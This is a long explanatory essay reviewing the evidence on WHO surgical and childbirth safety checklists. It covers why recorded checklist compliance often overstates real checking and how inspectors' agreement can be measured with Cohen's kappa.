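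De Jager and colleagues found statistically significant improvements at only three of the eight hospitals, in Jordan, the Philippines and England, and no significant change at the other five. In Manila, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, almost entirely because surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. No single hospital had enough patients to reveal a modest benefit, so the lack of significant change in Seattle or Auckland doesn't show that the checklist failed there. But the average of all eight hospitals is a poor guide to what any one of them gained.

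De Jager and colleagues also point out that only about half of surgical complications are thought to be preventable, so a fall of much more than half probably has other causes too. That argument is weaker for a hospital where a fifth of patients had infected wounds, because more of those infections may have been preventable. Still, the study had no comparison hospital without the checklist during the same months, so nobody can tell how much outcomes would have improved without it.

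### A randomized rollout in Norway

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. The specialties began without the checklist, then adopted it in random order, three to four weeks apart, and kept it. For a time some specialties had the checklist while others did not, which helps to separate its effect from a general improvement in care.

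Before the checklist, 19.9% of procedures led to a complication. Accounts of the trial put the rate afterwards at either 11.5% or 12.4%, because Haugen and colleagues made two comparisons.

| Procedures | Number | With a complication |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 2,212 | 19.9% |
| After, all procedures | 3,083 | 12.4% |
| After, all three parts of the checklist done | 2,263 | 11.5% |
| After, checklist partly done or not done | 820 | about 15% |

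The 12.4% is the better figure for judging the checklist. It includes every procedure after a specialty adopted the checklist, whether or not the team used it, and the timing of adoption was randomized. Teams were not randomly assigned to complete all three parts, and a team may abandon the checklist when a patient starts to bleed. The incomplete checklist is then associated with a bad outcome it did not cause.

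The last row can be calculated from the two above it, and it is a little awkward for the checklist's supporters. Patients whose teams skipped some or all of the list did worse than fully checked patients, as expected, but noticeably better than patients before the rollout. Perhaps even a partial checklist helps, or perhaps something other than the checklist had also changed.

The mix of patients changed. Orthopaedics adopted the checklist first and so used it longest. Its share of procedures rose from 33% before the checklist to 55% after, and its patients had lower odds of a complication than heart, chest, brain or general surgery patients. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, general health, urgency and type of anaesthesia, and still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist (odds ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.59 to 2.40).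 However, they left the 820 procedures without a complete checklist out of the adjusted analysis. They also treated each procedure as independent, although only five specialties switched to the checklist, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than that interval suggests.

The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the change was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the fall came from the smaller hospital, where the rate went from 1.9% to 0.2%, compared with 1.4% to 1.3% at the larger one.

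In a parallel study of the same rollout, Haugen and colleagues did not find the improvement in safety culture they had expected, although teams felt better able to handle complex situations. The researchers also noticed, informally, that teams had begun to pause, introduce themselves and hold briefings before the day's list of operations.

Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, returned to one of the hospitals to find out which parts of care had improved. They counted the checklist as well implemented when a team did all three parts. When it was well implemented, the share of patients who got an antibiotic before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, the use of warming blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%, and surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

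These numbers give a rough upper limit on how much the reminders alone could have reduced infections. Suppose that an antibiotic given in time prevents every infection. All the infections before the checklist would then have come from the 45.5% of patients who did not get one in time. That group shrank to 36.9%, so the infection rate would have fallen from 7.4% to 6.0%. If warming blankets also prevented every infection, and staff used them independently of antibiotics, the rate would have fallen to about 5.3%. The hospital recorded 3.6%. Even on these assumptions, which are far too generous, better recall of the two steps can't explain the whole improvement. Better teamwork could explain the rest, but so could other items on the list, the changing mix of patients, or differences in how doctors recorded infections.

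### A whole province at once

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist with one starting three months after. The periods covered 109,341 procedures before the checklist and 106,370 after.

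The adjusted risk of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of a complication fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Unplanned returns to the operating theatre fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, while deep vein blood clots rose from 0.03% to 0.07%. When so many outcomes are compared, a few such differences in either direction are likely to occur by chance.

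Hospitals reported 92% compliance with the checklist for April to June 2010 and at least 98% afterwards. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% for January to June 2013, and the lowest figure among them was 91.6%. The 2013 figures date from well after the months in which Urbach and colleagues counted deaths. Because the hospitals supplied all the figures themselves, the figures are completion records and give little evidence of how faithfully teams followed the checklist.

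The checklist may have prevented some deaths in Ontario even though the result was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months across the province, a worthwhile gain. The study does rule out a fall of nearly half, at least for the checklist as Ontario introduced it.

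### The 2019 argument

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* was a debate between the two sides in the BMJ, a medical journal. David Urbach and Justin Dimick, both surgeons, answered yes, while Haynes and Gawande answered no.

Urbach and Dimick found it implausible that confirming a patient's name and reviewing a few routine precautions could halve deaths. Modern hospitals already required most of the steps, and nobody had shown that any one of them reduced surgical deaths. They argued that the large effects came from before-and-after studies or from favorable selections of patients and hospitals. In a Dutch hospital, for instance, patients had much lower odds of dying when the team completed the whole checklist, but those teams may have differed from the others in many ways. They also criticized the Norwegian trial for excluding patients whose teams did not complete the list.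 That criticism applies to the trial's headline figure, but not to the 12.4% figure.

Haynes and Gawande replied that the checklist works when hospitals introduce it properly. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with coaching and team training, but did not fall at the state's other hospitals. Staff at the participating hospitals reported better communication, and deaths fell more where communication improved more. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasized the checklist, while patients who did not have operations saw no such change.

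The two pairs agreed on more than the headline suggests. Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep using the checklist because they thought it improved teamwork, involved nurses more and raised staff satisfaction. Haynes and Gawande accepted that the teams best able to improve may also be the ones that adopt the checklist well. The two pairs still disagreed about whether to credit the checklist with the lives saved. Gawande disclosed that he earns royalties from writing about checklists, but this doesn't settle the argument.

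### Which explanations hold up

Weak study designs only partly explain why the two studies disagree. Neither Haynes's study nor the Ontario study had comparison hospitals, and surgical deaths tend to fall over time, so both should have been biased towards finding a benefit. They differed more in how hospitals came to be included. The eight hospitals in Haynes's study had joined a research project and knew they were being studied, whereas Urbach and colleagues included nearly every hospital in Ontario. Six of the Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after the checklist was introduced, and three had significantly more. If each hospital had reported its own results, there would probably have been more papers from the six than from the three or from the 92 with no significant change.

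Ontario's many low-risk patients didn't mask a dramatic effect on everyone else. About 61% of the procedures were day surgery, and a fifth were on eyes, so few of these patients would have died with or without the checklist. But inpatients had a 1.71% risk of death before the checklist, slightly above the 1.5% in Haynes's hospitals, and their risk fell only to 1.58%. Among emergency patients it fell from 4.51% to 4.12%. Neither fall was significant, and both were of about the same relative size as the fall for all patients.

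Complications are harder to compare. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which showed a surgical wound infection rate of 0.61%, a tenth of the rate in Haynes's study. Day surgery accounts for some of that gap, but they acknowledge that such records are worse than reading patients' charts or following patients directly. Their study could therefore have missed a real reduction in minor infections.

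Haynes and Gawande objected that Ontario's analysis was done too soon, only three months after the checklists were introduced. But Haynes's own study also used periods of about three months, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods. A province may need more time than eight well-supported hospitals because staff in a research project get help that others don't, but in that case the underlying explanation would be the lack of support.

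The remaining explanation, that Ontario mandated the checklist without preparing teams to use it, is the most convincing but hard to prove. Ontario didn't require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals had some special programme or education for the checklist. The survey didn't establish how good these were. Training could matter a great deal. In one American study that de Jager and colleagues describe, complications fell from about 24% to 15.9% after three sessions of teamwork training, before staff used any checklist, and then to 8.2% with the checklist. But in a British study that gave teams a day's training and six weeks of coaching, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, while they fell slightly in a comparison group. The British study's groups were small and its analysts did not adjust for differences between patients, so it is weak evidence that training does harm, but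 training does not guarantee fewer complications either.

The South Carolina result has a similar weakness. Hospitals chose to join the programme and then had to complete it, and a hospital with capable managers and cooperative surgeons is more likely to do both. Such a hospital might have reduced its deaths with a different programme or without one.

In 2004, 103 intensive care units in Michigan began a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters placed in large veins. It combined a short list of precautions with efforts to change how staff worked, and *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports a resulting 66% fall in infections. England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011, and infections in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, though units varied widely in how they detected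 and reported infections. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, for which researchers spent time in the English units, reports that in 11 of the 17 participating units, collecting infection data was the most prominent or only response to the programme. Staff already knew the recommended precautions and widely used them, even in two units that had not joined. If the list was in use with and without the programme, a fall in infections can't show what the list contributed, and the researchers would have had the same difficulty crediting the programme.

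### What the reviews conclude

De Jager and colleagues judged the evidence too uneven to pool. Twenty of their 25 studies measured complications, which fell significantly in ten and rose in one. Eighteen measured deaths, which fell significantly in four and rose in one. By their count, deaths fell significantly in three of four studies from developing countries and in none of 13 from developed countries. The count for developed countries is slightly too low, because one Dutch study found a modest fall in deaths after adjusting for differences between patients (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.73 to 0.98).

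One possible reason for the divide between rich and poor countries is that poorer hospitals have more preventable complications to begin with. Another is that hospitals in rich countries were already doing most of what the checklist asks. De Jager and colleagues call these theories largely speculative.

Urbach and Dimick described the Norwegian study as the only published randomized trial, but the review includes another. Chaudhary and colleagues randomly assigned 700 patients at an Indian hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Without it, 10% of patients died, compared with 5.7% with it, or about 35 and 20 deaths if the groups were equal in size. The overall complication rate was 52% without the checklist and 46% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The treating teams knew which patients had the checklist. They might also have carried habits from the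 checklist into operations without it, which would have made the checklist look less effective than it was.

Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2017), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, pooled the results, beginning with their own data on 44,814 patients at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. The checklist was used for 90% of these patients. After adjustment, patients who had surgery with the checklist had about half the odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.49) but about the same odds of a complication (1.02). These results are strange if the checklist saves lives by preventing complications. Good teams might be better at rescuing patients once something has gone wrong or, as Abbott and colleagues suggest, hospitals that use the checklist routinely might be better hospitals.

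Across 11 studies with 453,292 patients, the odds of death were 25% lower with the checklist, and the odds of a complication were 27% lower. Results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, so these averages do not predict the checklist's effect at another hospital.

*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies, of which only 38% described how teams went through the list. Most of the research therefore does not distinguish a hurried recital from a real conversation. In the studies that did describe the process, the benefit was clearer for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications or deaths. This is consistent with a checklist that gets people to talk but only sometimes changes what happens to the patient.

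### Safer practice without fewer deaths: childbirth

The World Health Organization also has a Safe Childbirth Checklist. It covers 28 practices at four pauses: on admission, just before the mother pushes or has a caesarean, soon after the birth, and at discharge. Items include washing hands, taking the mother's blood pressure, and giving the drug oxytocin straight after the birth to prevent bleeding.

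The main test was the BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh, India. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) reports that researchers matched 120 health facilities in 60 pairs and randomly chose one facility in each pair to get the checklist with eight months of coaching. They then recorded outcomes for 157,145 mothers and babies in the week after birth.

At two months, birth attendants with the checklist completed 72.8% of the 18 practices observers could watch, compared with 41.7% in the comparison facilities. At 12 months, after coaching had ended, the figures were 61.7% and 43.9%. This is strong evidence that a checklist with coaching gets more steps done, and that part of the effect fades after coaching ends.

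Death or severe harm to mother or baby occurred in 15.1% of cases with the checklist and 15.3% without it (relative risk 0.99, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). Unlike the surgical studies, this was a very large randomized trial, and it measured practice as well as outcomes. The checklist would have looked successful in a before-and-after study that measured only practice.

Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, looked for a link between these practices and perinatal deaths in 3,274 observed births from both groups of facilities. Each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds that a live-born baby would die in its first week, and no single practice could account for this association.

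That association probably isn't mostly causal. At 12 months, the checklist facilities were still doing about three more of the 18 practices than the others. If each practice had cut the odds of an early death by 22%, three would have more than halved them, and an effect that large would almost certainly have shown up in a trial of 157,000 births. More likely, facilities that do more of the practices are better staffed or better run in other ways. Sometimes a death is also the reason a practice was skipped. Babies who weren't weighed had about three times the death rate of those who were, because staff generally don't weigh a baby who has died.

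Some of the practices also depend on what staff do next. A checklist that prompts a nurse to take a mother's blood pressure can save a life only if someone then recognizes a dangerous reading and has the drugs, skill and time to treat it. Observers could record that the nurse took the reading, but they didn't assess whether she took it correctly or how anyone responded to a dangerous one. Half the women gave birth within two hours of arriving, which left little time to act.

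### Fewer stillbirths while someone was watching

*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, February 2026) pooled BetterBirth with two smaller randomized trials in Indonesia and Pakistan. More than nine-tenths of the 169,511 births were from India. Facilities with the checklist carried out 3.6 more of 15 essential birth practices than facilities without it. Deaths did not differ significantly across the full sample.

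One result looks hopeful, but it comes from only the facilities and months in which observers were present. In that subset, facilities with the checklist had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births (interval 1.1 to 18.5). Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the checklist may reduce stillbirths where conditions let staff follow it, and that poor use elsewhere may have hidden the benefit.

There are reasons to doubt this estimate even without considering the observers. The facilities started with about 16 stillbirths per 1,000 births, so the estimate implies a fall of more than half. Perinatal deaths, which include stillbirths, fell much less over the same months, and the fall was not statistically significant, which is odd if so many stillbirths were prevented. Several of the practices that improved most, such as taking the newborn's temperature and starting breastfeeding, also happen after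 the birth, too late to prevent a stillbirth. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that earlier steps, such as detecting high blood pressure, might be responsible.

The observers make the result even harder to interpret. They were present in the comparison facilities too, so being watched can't by itself explain why the checklist facilities did better, but it may have affected the two groups differently. Staff who had the checklist may have used it properly only when observed, in which case the checklist works when staff use it. Or they may have known from the list what the observers were looking for, and taken more care of every patient while observed, including in ways that no item asks for. The checklist would then mainly be a reminder to behave well while being watched. Either explanation would produce fewer stillbirths in the observed months and no difference overall.

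Comparing the observed subset with the full sample also partly means comparing different facilities. In India, the observed facilities were all in just one of the trial's five regions, and in Indonesia and Pakistan, the researchers chose facilities with enough births to observe.

In an analysis they describe as post hoc, Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that the checklist led to 14.5 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 among those who actually used it. Even under observation, staff used the checklist in only 60% of births in India, 54% in Pakistan and 36% in Indonesia, so the calculation scales up the difference between the two groups to allow for the births without it. If part of that difference came from staff being watched, the estimate still includes that part, scaled up, as an effect of the checklist.

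To separate the effect of the checklist from that of the observers, researchers would have to randomly assign both checklists and observers, then compare stillbirths in facilities with both, either one, or neither. The counts would have to come from records that staff keep the same way whether or not an observer is there. Kaplan and colleagues mention another randomized trial of the childbirth checklist, now under way in several countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which may at least show whether the fall in stillbirths happens again.

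## When the completion record stands in for the check

In the childbirth trials, researchers knew how often staff used the checklist because they had put observers in the room. Hospital managers can rarely do that and usually see only the forms afterwards.

### How a tick loses its meaning

At first, a completion record is usually an honest by-product of checking. A nurse asks about allergies, hears the answer and ticks the box. A manager who wasn't there counts the ticks instead. Once the count goes into a report, the hospital's board or the health ministry expects it to be high. Ticking takes the nurse a second, but the check requires the surgeon to stop, the anaesthetist to listen, and somebody to object if they don't. If the surgeon won't stop, the nurse can avoid an awkward question by ticking the box anyway.

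Suppose teams check properly in 60 of 100 operations. Nurses tick the form for all 60 and, out of haste, for 4 of the other 40, so 94% of the ticked forms (60 of 64) reflect a proper check. Managers then start to reward high compliance, and nurses tick the form for 38 of the other 40. Reported compliance rises from 64% to 98%, although teams check no more often than before. Only 61% of ticked forms (60 of 98) now reflect a proper check, which is barely above the 60% rate for all operations, so a ticked form is very weak evidence that the team checked properly.

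The pressure may also lead to some extra checks, but the manager would see about 98% either way. The near-perfect figures that Ontario's hospitals reported have the same weakness. Staff can record checks they haven't made without meaning to lie. A nurse may tick "antibiotic given" because the anaesthetist always gives it, much as pilots answer a checklist item without looking.

### Recorded and observed use

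In *Implementing a surgical checklist: more than checking a box*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found that staff at a children's hospital often neglected individual items, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the list. Yet Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) report in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* that the hospital's own records showed teams had completed the pause before the incision every time.

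In Colorado, more than 90% of hospitals answering a survey reported using the checklist. Biffl and colleagues then had theatre staff at ten hospitals discreetly watch 854 operations they were not taking part in. Teams almost always confirmed the patient and the procedure (95% to 99%), but they introduced themselves in only 30% of operations, heard the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%, and discussed expected blood loss in 19%. The survey answers were true in a sense, since a hospital can adopt a checklist that its teams only partly use.

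"Compliance" can mean very different things even when it is measured from records alone. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected records of 8,622 operations from 12 hospitals and found that staff had applied each section of the checklist in an average of 91% of operations. A section counted as applied if at least one item was ticked. Even by that generous definition, staff had applied all three sections in 79% of operations. Fridrich and colleagues could not verify the hospitals' figures, and warn that high rates may create a false sense of safety. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, 93% of patients' charts contained the form but only 22% had every item ticked.

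More recent studies have used the OR Black Box, a system that records video and sound in the operating theatre. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for the time-out in 212 blood vessel procedures at a Belgian hospital. The table also includes a British study by Pickering and colleagues, which Biffl and colleagues describe.

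| Study | How researchers observed | Recorded | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering and colleagues, 294 operations | Watched in five hospitals | Checklist used in 95% | All information communicated in 55% |
| Møller and colleagues, 45 operations | Video | 89% of items | 47% of items |
| Rennie and colleagues, 212 procedures | Video | 95.5% of items | 46.8% of items |

In Copenhagen, then, at least 42 of every 100 items were ticked although nobody had addressed them aloud at the right time. These made up nearly half of all the ticks. The work behind them may still have been done, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone spoke about it. If an anaesthetist silently tested the pulse oximeter, the check was not counted. Silence may not matter when the item concerns a piece of equipment, but it is a failure when the item is meant to inform the whole team.

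The pattern of ticks in the Copenhagen records also looks suspicious. Five sign-in items, including antibiotics and expected blood loss, were ticked in all 31 of the fuller records and in none of the other 14. This suggests that people ticked boxes in blocks, because real checks are patchier. On video, no team covered more than 60% of the sign-in items. The records showed a sign-out in 93% of operations, but the videos showed a sign-out in 80%.

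All the staff had agreed to the recording, so they may have behaved better than usual. *Black Box Technology Shines Light on Improving OR Safety, Efficiency* (Peregrin, 2023) reports that Teodor Grantcharov, one of the Copenhagen researchers, also invented the recorder, so he has an interest in showing that hospitals need it. However, the British observers found a large gap without using it.

*The OR Black Box*, a summary by the recorder's maker of a study of 3,879 operations, reports that teams held the time-out in every operation but scored 61% for how well they covered its items. A manager who asked only whether the time-out had taken place would have found nothing wrong.

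The 2025 review *Beyond compliance* pooled 13 studies and put compliance at 73% and completeness at 51%. The completeness estimate has a confidence interval of 37% to 66%, so it doesn't support the review's conclusion that fewer than half of operations worldwide fully follow the checklist. Chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies, and the pool combines Fridrich and colleagues' records with direct observations. The review supports the view that incomplete use is common, but its averages are a poor benchmark for any particular hospital.

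### Why staff tick what they have not done

Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in 2011 for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. Several said that staff marked the checklist as complete when it was not. One surgeon said that nurses tended to mark it complete because otherwise the manager would ask "how come this case went ahead". Another said that a team could do part of the list and count the whole as done. Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of how false records come about than of how common they are.

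For *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013) spent 112 hours in operating theatres at two British hospitals and one in a low-income African country. The African hospital had no surgical markers, but its forms always recorded that someone had marked the site. Teams never introduced themselves, but the nurse always ticked the box for introductions. During one operation, an observer saw a tick for "specimen is correctly labelled" while the specimen was still inside the patient. The nurse usually filled in the form alone, based on what he or she thought had happened.

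Nobody at this hospital monitored the checklist, and nothing happened to staff who left it blank, so the false ticks were not a response to managers rewarding a count. Aveling and colleagues attribute them partly to fear. Staff did not trust the hospital or the courts to treat them fairly if a patient came to harm, and a low-ranking nurse couldn't make a surgeon take part in the check. A complete form gives staff some protection under those conditions.

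The British hospitals audited the checklist and could discipline staff who refused to use it. Teams used it in every operation the researchers watched, and read it aloud, but they did parts of it badly. They often held the sign-in after the patient was under anaesthetic, too late for the patient to confirm anything, and the surgeon had sometimes left before the sign-out. Auditing probably helped get the checklist used, but the audits mostly did not capture how teams used it.

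### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, gave the best-known general account of this problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wrote about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't examine everything an organization does, so they increasingly examine its systems for controlling itself. An organization that expects such an audit has good reason to build systems that are easy to audit, with written procedures and signed forms. The auditor finds the forms in order, which reassures the public, although nobody may have looked closely at the work. Power called these practices rituals of verification. He also noticed that when an audited organization fails, people usually demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing works.

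The surgical studies fit much of Power's argument. A hospital audit that counts forms checks whether the hospital has a system for checking, which is only indirect evidence of whether the team paused. But the argument is mainly about why audit spreads and reassures people. It doesn't establish how often audits are empty, and the British hospitals suggest that even a crude audit can change what staff do.

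John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite studied the regulation of nursing homes in Australia, England and the United States for *Regulating Aged Care* (2007). They took the term "ritualism" from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it to mean following the approved means of reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal. For example, a nursing home might keep immaculate care plans that don't affect how anyone looks after the residents.

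Ritualism is harder to detect than refusal. When a surgeon in one British operating theatre dismissed the checklist and walked away, everyone in the room could see it. But a team that recites the items while opening instruments completes the same form as a team that listens. Braithwaite and colleagues thought regulators could do better by paying attention to residents' lives, building on what a nursing home already does well, and applying tougher sanctions only when persuasion fails. Power focused more on diagnosing the problem. They agree that adding paperwork would not help much, because a home that is already good at paperwork will produce the extra paperwork too.

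### When staff call the list a waste of time

In *Safe surgery checklist*, a 2026 review of 43 studies, Pereira, Cruz and colleagues estimate that 22% of professionals consider the list a waste of time, 14% consider it redundant, and 44% resist it or don't believe in its benefits. These estimates varied greatly between studies, and the categories probably overlap. In *Barriers and facilitators associated with the implementation of surgical safety checklists*, Paterson, McKie and colleagues (2024) likewise found that duplication of existing checks hindered use, as did complacency and hierarchy, and that use also depended on whether surgeons took part.

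Some staff complaints about checklists are right, though they are easy to dismiss as resistance to overcome. British staff objected that the checklist repeated equipment counts they already did, and Aveling and colleagues found those counts extremely thorough. When nurses already count reliably, a checklist item to confirm that they have finished adds little beyond a reminder.

Introductions are a more awkward case. An anaesthetist at one of the British hospitals refused to give his name because everyone knew each other by then, which was a reasonable objection in a settled team. But Møller and colleagues saw people join operations partway through to replace staff who were taking breaks or finishing their shifts, and no team repeated a pause for them. The list includes introductions when the team may already know one another, but not when a stranger takes over.

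The complaint that a disaster "never happens here" deserves less respect. In Aveling and colleagues' study, staff at all three hospitals thought this about some of the incidents on the list. Yet the African hospital had performed major operations on the wrong patients, and one of the British hospitals had operated on the wrong site. Personal experience is a bad guide to such events. Suppose surgeons operate on the wrong site once in every 100,000 operations, and each surgeon does 300 operations a year for 30 years. More than nine in ten would retire without ever making the mistake, but it would happen about every five years at a hospital doing 20,000 operations a year.

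Staff are most likely to be right that an item is unnecessary when another reliable check already covers it, or when it has no bearing on the case. If such items stay on the checklist, people who tick one pointless box find it easier to tick the next without checking. Removing them also has risks. Gagliardi and colleagues found that hospitals had altered the checklist so heavily to fit existing routines that the team sometimes no longer met to talk, which was much of the checklist's purpose.

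Dividing responsibility for the checklist can also help. Gagliardi and colleagues describe a hospital study in which each profession led the part of the list closest to its own work. Completion of all items rose to 97%, from 54% when surgeons led the whole list, and was still at that level 18 months later. Dividing the list this way spares a junior nurse from having to force a check on an unwilling surgeon.

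### What records are still good for

Completion records are useful even though some are false. A signature makes a particular person answerable for a check, and a manager who knows that one department never does the sign-out can ask why. Many of the Canadian staff wanted more monitoring, including random audits by people from outside the team, and wanted to see the results. In the study of 3,879 operations, people knew that end-of-surgery debriefs had improved after the hospital changed its policy only because the debriefs were scored.

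Records also help after something goes wrong. AAMC's *Why every operating room needs a black box*, which favors the recorders, points out that hospital reviews usually rely on people's memories, which adrenaline and time can blur. That is a good argument for recordings, drug charts and instrument readings, but a weaker one for ticked boxes, because a tick shows only that somebody ticked the box. An investigator may waste time looking for a cause elsewhere because the form shows the step as done.

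In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the Belgian study, Turley and Brindle (2026) identify another flaw in ordinary audits. The person who reports on a team's compliance usually belongs to that team and may be under pressure to report that all went well. Managers could reduce that pressure by making it safe to leave a box blank, as the "not observed" option on US restaurant inspection forms does for inspectors. If a nurse can record "surgeon absent" without getting into trouble, the form may show lower compliance, but the remaining ticks will be better evidence that the checks were done.

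### Telling checking from ticking

**Unannounced observation** is the most direct way to find out whether a team speaks the items at the right moment and with everyone present. The observer can't see whether people are thinking about the answers, and may not know whether the answers are true. Being watched also changes what people do. At the African hospital, use of the checklist rose from a few operations to all of them by the last two days of a two-week visit, though the forms became no more complete. In Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues' *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (2019), two observers who were openly present at a Swiss hospital found that teams covered nearly every time-out item 96% to 100% of the time. The teams acknowledged the observers in 21% of the observations. Being watched may make a team read the list, but only 7 of 32 sign-outs were done properly, mostly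 because someone needed for the sign-out had left or was busy.

The Colorado observers avoided much of this problem because the teams didn't know they were being assessed. But the observers were rating their own colleagues, and secret observation may damage trust once staff learn of it. Staff can stop noticing cameras, as Turley and Brindle hope, but the Copenhagen researchers switched the recorder off unless everyone had consented.

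**Asking for the evidence behind a tick** takes less effort. A form can require the time of the antibiotic dose, which an auditor can then compare with the drug chart and the time of the incision. Aveling and colleagues could tell that the ticks for site marking were false because they knew the hospital had no markers. Investigators of the Bedford crash used flight data to find out how rarely the pilots had done a full control check. This works only for acts that leave a trace. A conversation about the surgeon's worries leaves none unless someone records it, and the Copenhagen forms didn't include the time of each check. Asking for more evidence also adds documentation, and the Canadian nurses already had too much of it. If staff learn to produce the evidence without doing the check, the auditor again can't tell whether it was done.

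**Planting known errors** is the only one of these methods that measures the catch rate directly, because the tester knows which cases are flawed. Airport security, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The method can't distinguish a checker who looked but didn't recognize the error from one who never looked. It also takes many trials, because even if a team catches all 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could be as high as about 14% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). The test covers only errors the tester thought of, and staff may hear that it is under way. In surgery, nobody may put the wrong name on a real patient, so the tests would have to use simulations or paperwork that someone corrects before it can do harm.

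An organization could track every day how often a check finds anything. Suppose 2% of operations begin with a missing antibiotic and a careful check catches 80% of these omissions. A department should then find about 16 in 1,000 operations. If it reports none, its teams are almost certainly not looking or not recording what they find. But if an error occurs once in 100,000 operations, even perfect checkers would probably find none in 1,000, so a count of zero doesn't show whether they are looking. If a manager rewards high numbers of finds, staff will also report trivial ones. A department using the surgical checklist has little to compare its figure with because, as Biffl and colleagues note, the published studies don't show how often the checklist uncovers or averts an error.

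## Whether written criteria make checkers agree

If one surgical department reports twice as many missing antibiotics as another, its teams may forget them more often or may look harder for omissions. A hospital could find out which by having two people check the same operations separately, and other organizations can test their inspectors in the same way. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) gathers examples from across American government of how much inspectors differ. In one study, 40 nuclear inspectors had written rules to apply, yet some detected fewer than 10% of violations and others more than 60%. New York City's restaurant inspectors also had written rules, under which 28 points meant a failed inspection. Yet some gave an average of 15 points and others 50, according to an audit that Ho cites. The city assigned inspectors at random, so the stricter ones are unlikely to have had much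 dirtier restaurants.

Better criteria could still narrow such gaps, partly by making inspectors examine the same things. Ray Solis, a food inspector in King County, Washington, routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers, because a slicer that looks spotless can be dirty inside. A colleague who looks only at the outside will pass the same machine. Criteria can also set a common threshold. Health codes require "adequate spacing" between foods, which one inspector may read as a few inches and another as a separate shelf, whereas a maximum fridge temperature is a limit both can check with a thermometer. Finally, criteria can set how many points each violation loses, so that two inspectors who have both seen a dirty floor and undercooked chicken deduct the same total.

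The remedy depends on which of these is causing the disagreement. Ho describes two Seattle inspectors who watched a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. Both had seen the same thing, so a longer list of things to look at would not have helped them agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for the easy agreement between checkers who pass nearly everything, and researchers also use it for AI reviewers. It measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the checkers achieved:

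kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two inspectors separately visit the same 100 premises.

| | Second inspector fails it | Second inspector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector fails it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First inspector passes it | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

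The two inspectors agreed on 80 of the 100 premises, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 68. If each had failed 20 premises at random, both would have failed about 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) and both would have passed about 64 (0.8 × 0.8 × 100). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Both inspectors failed only 10 of the 30 premises that at least one of them failed.

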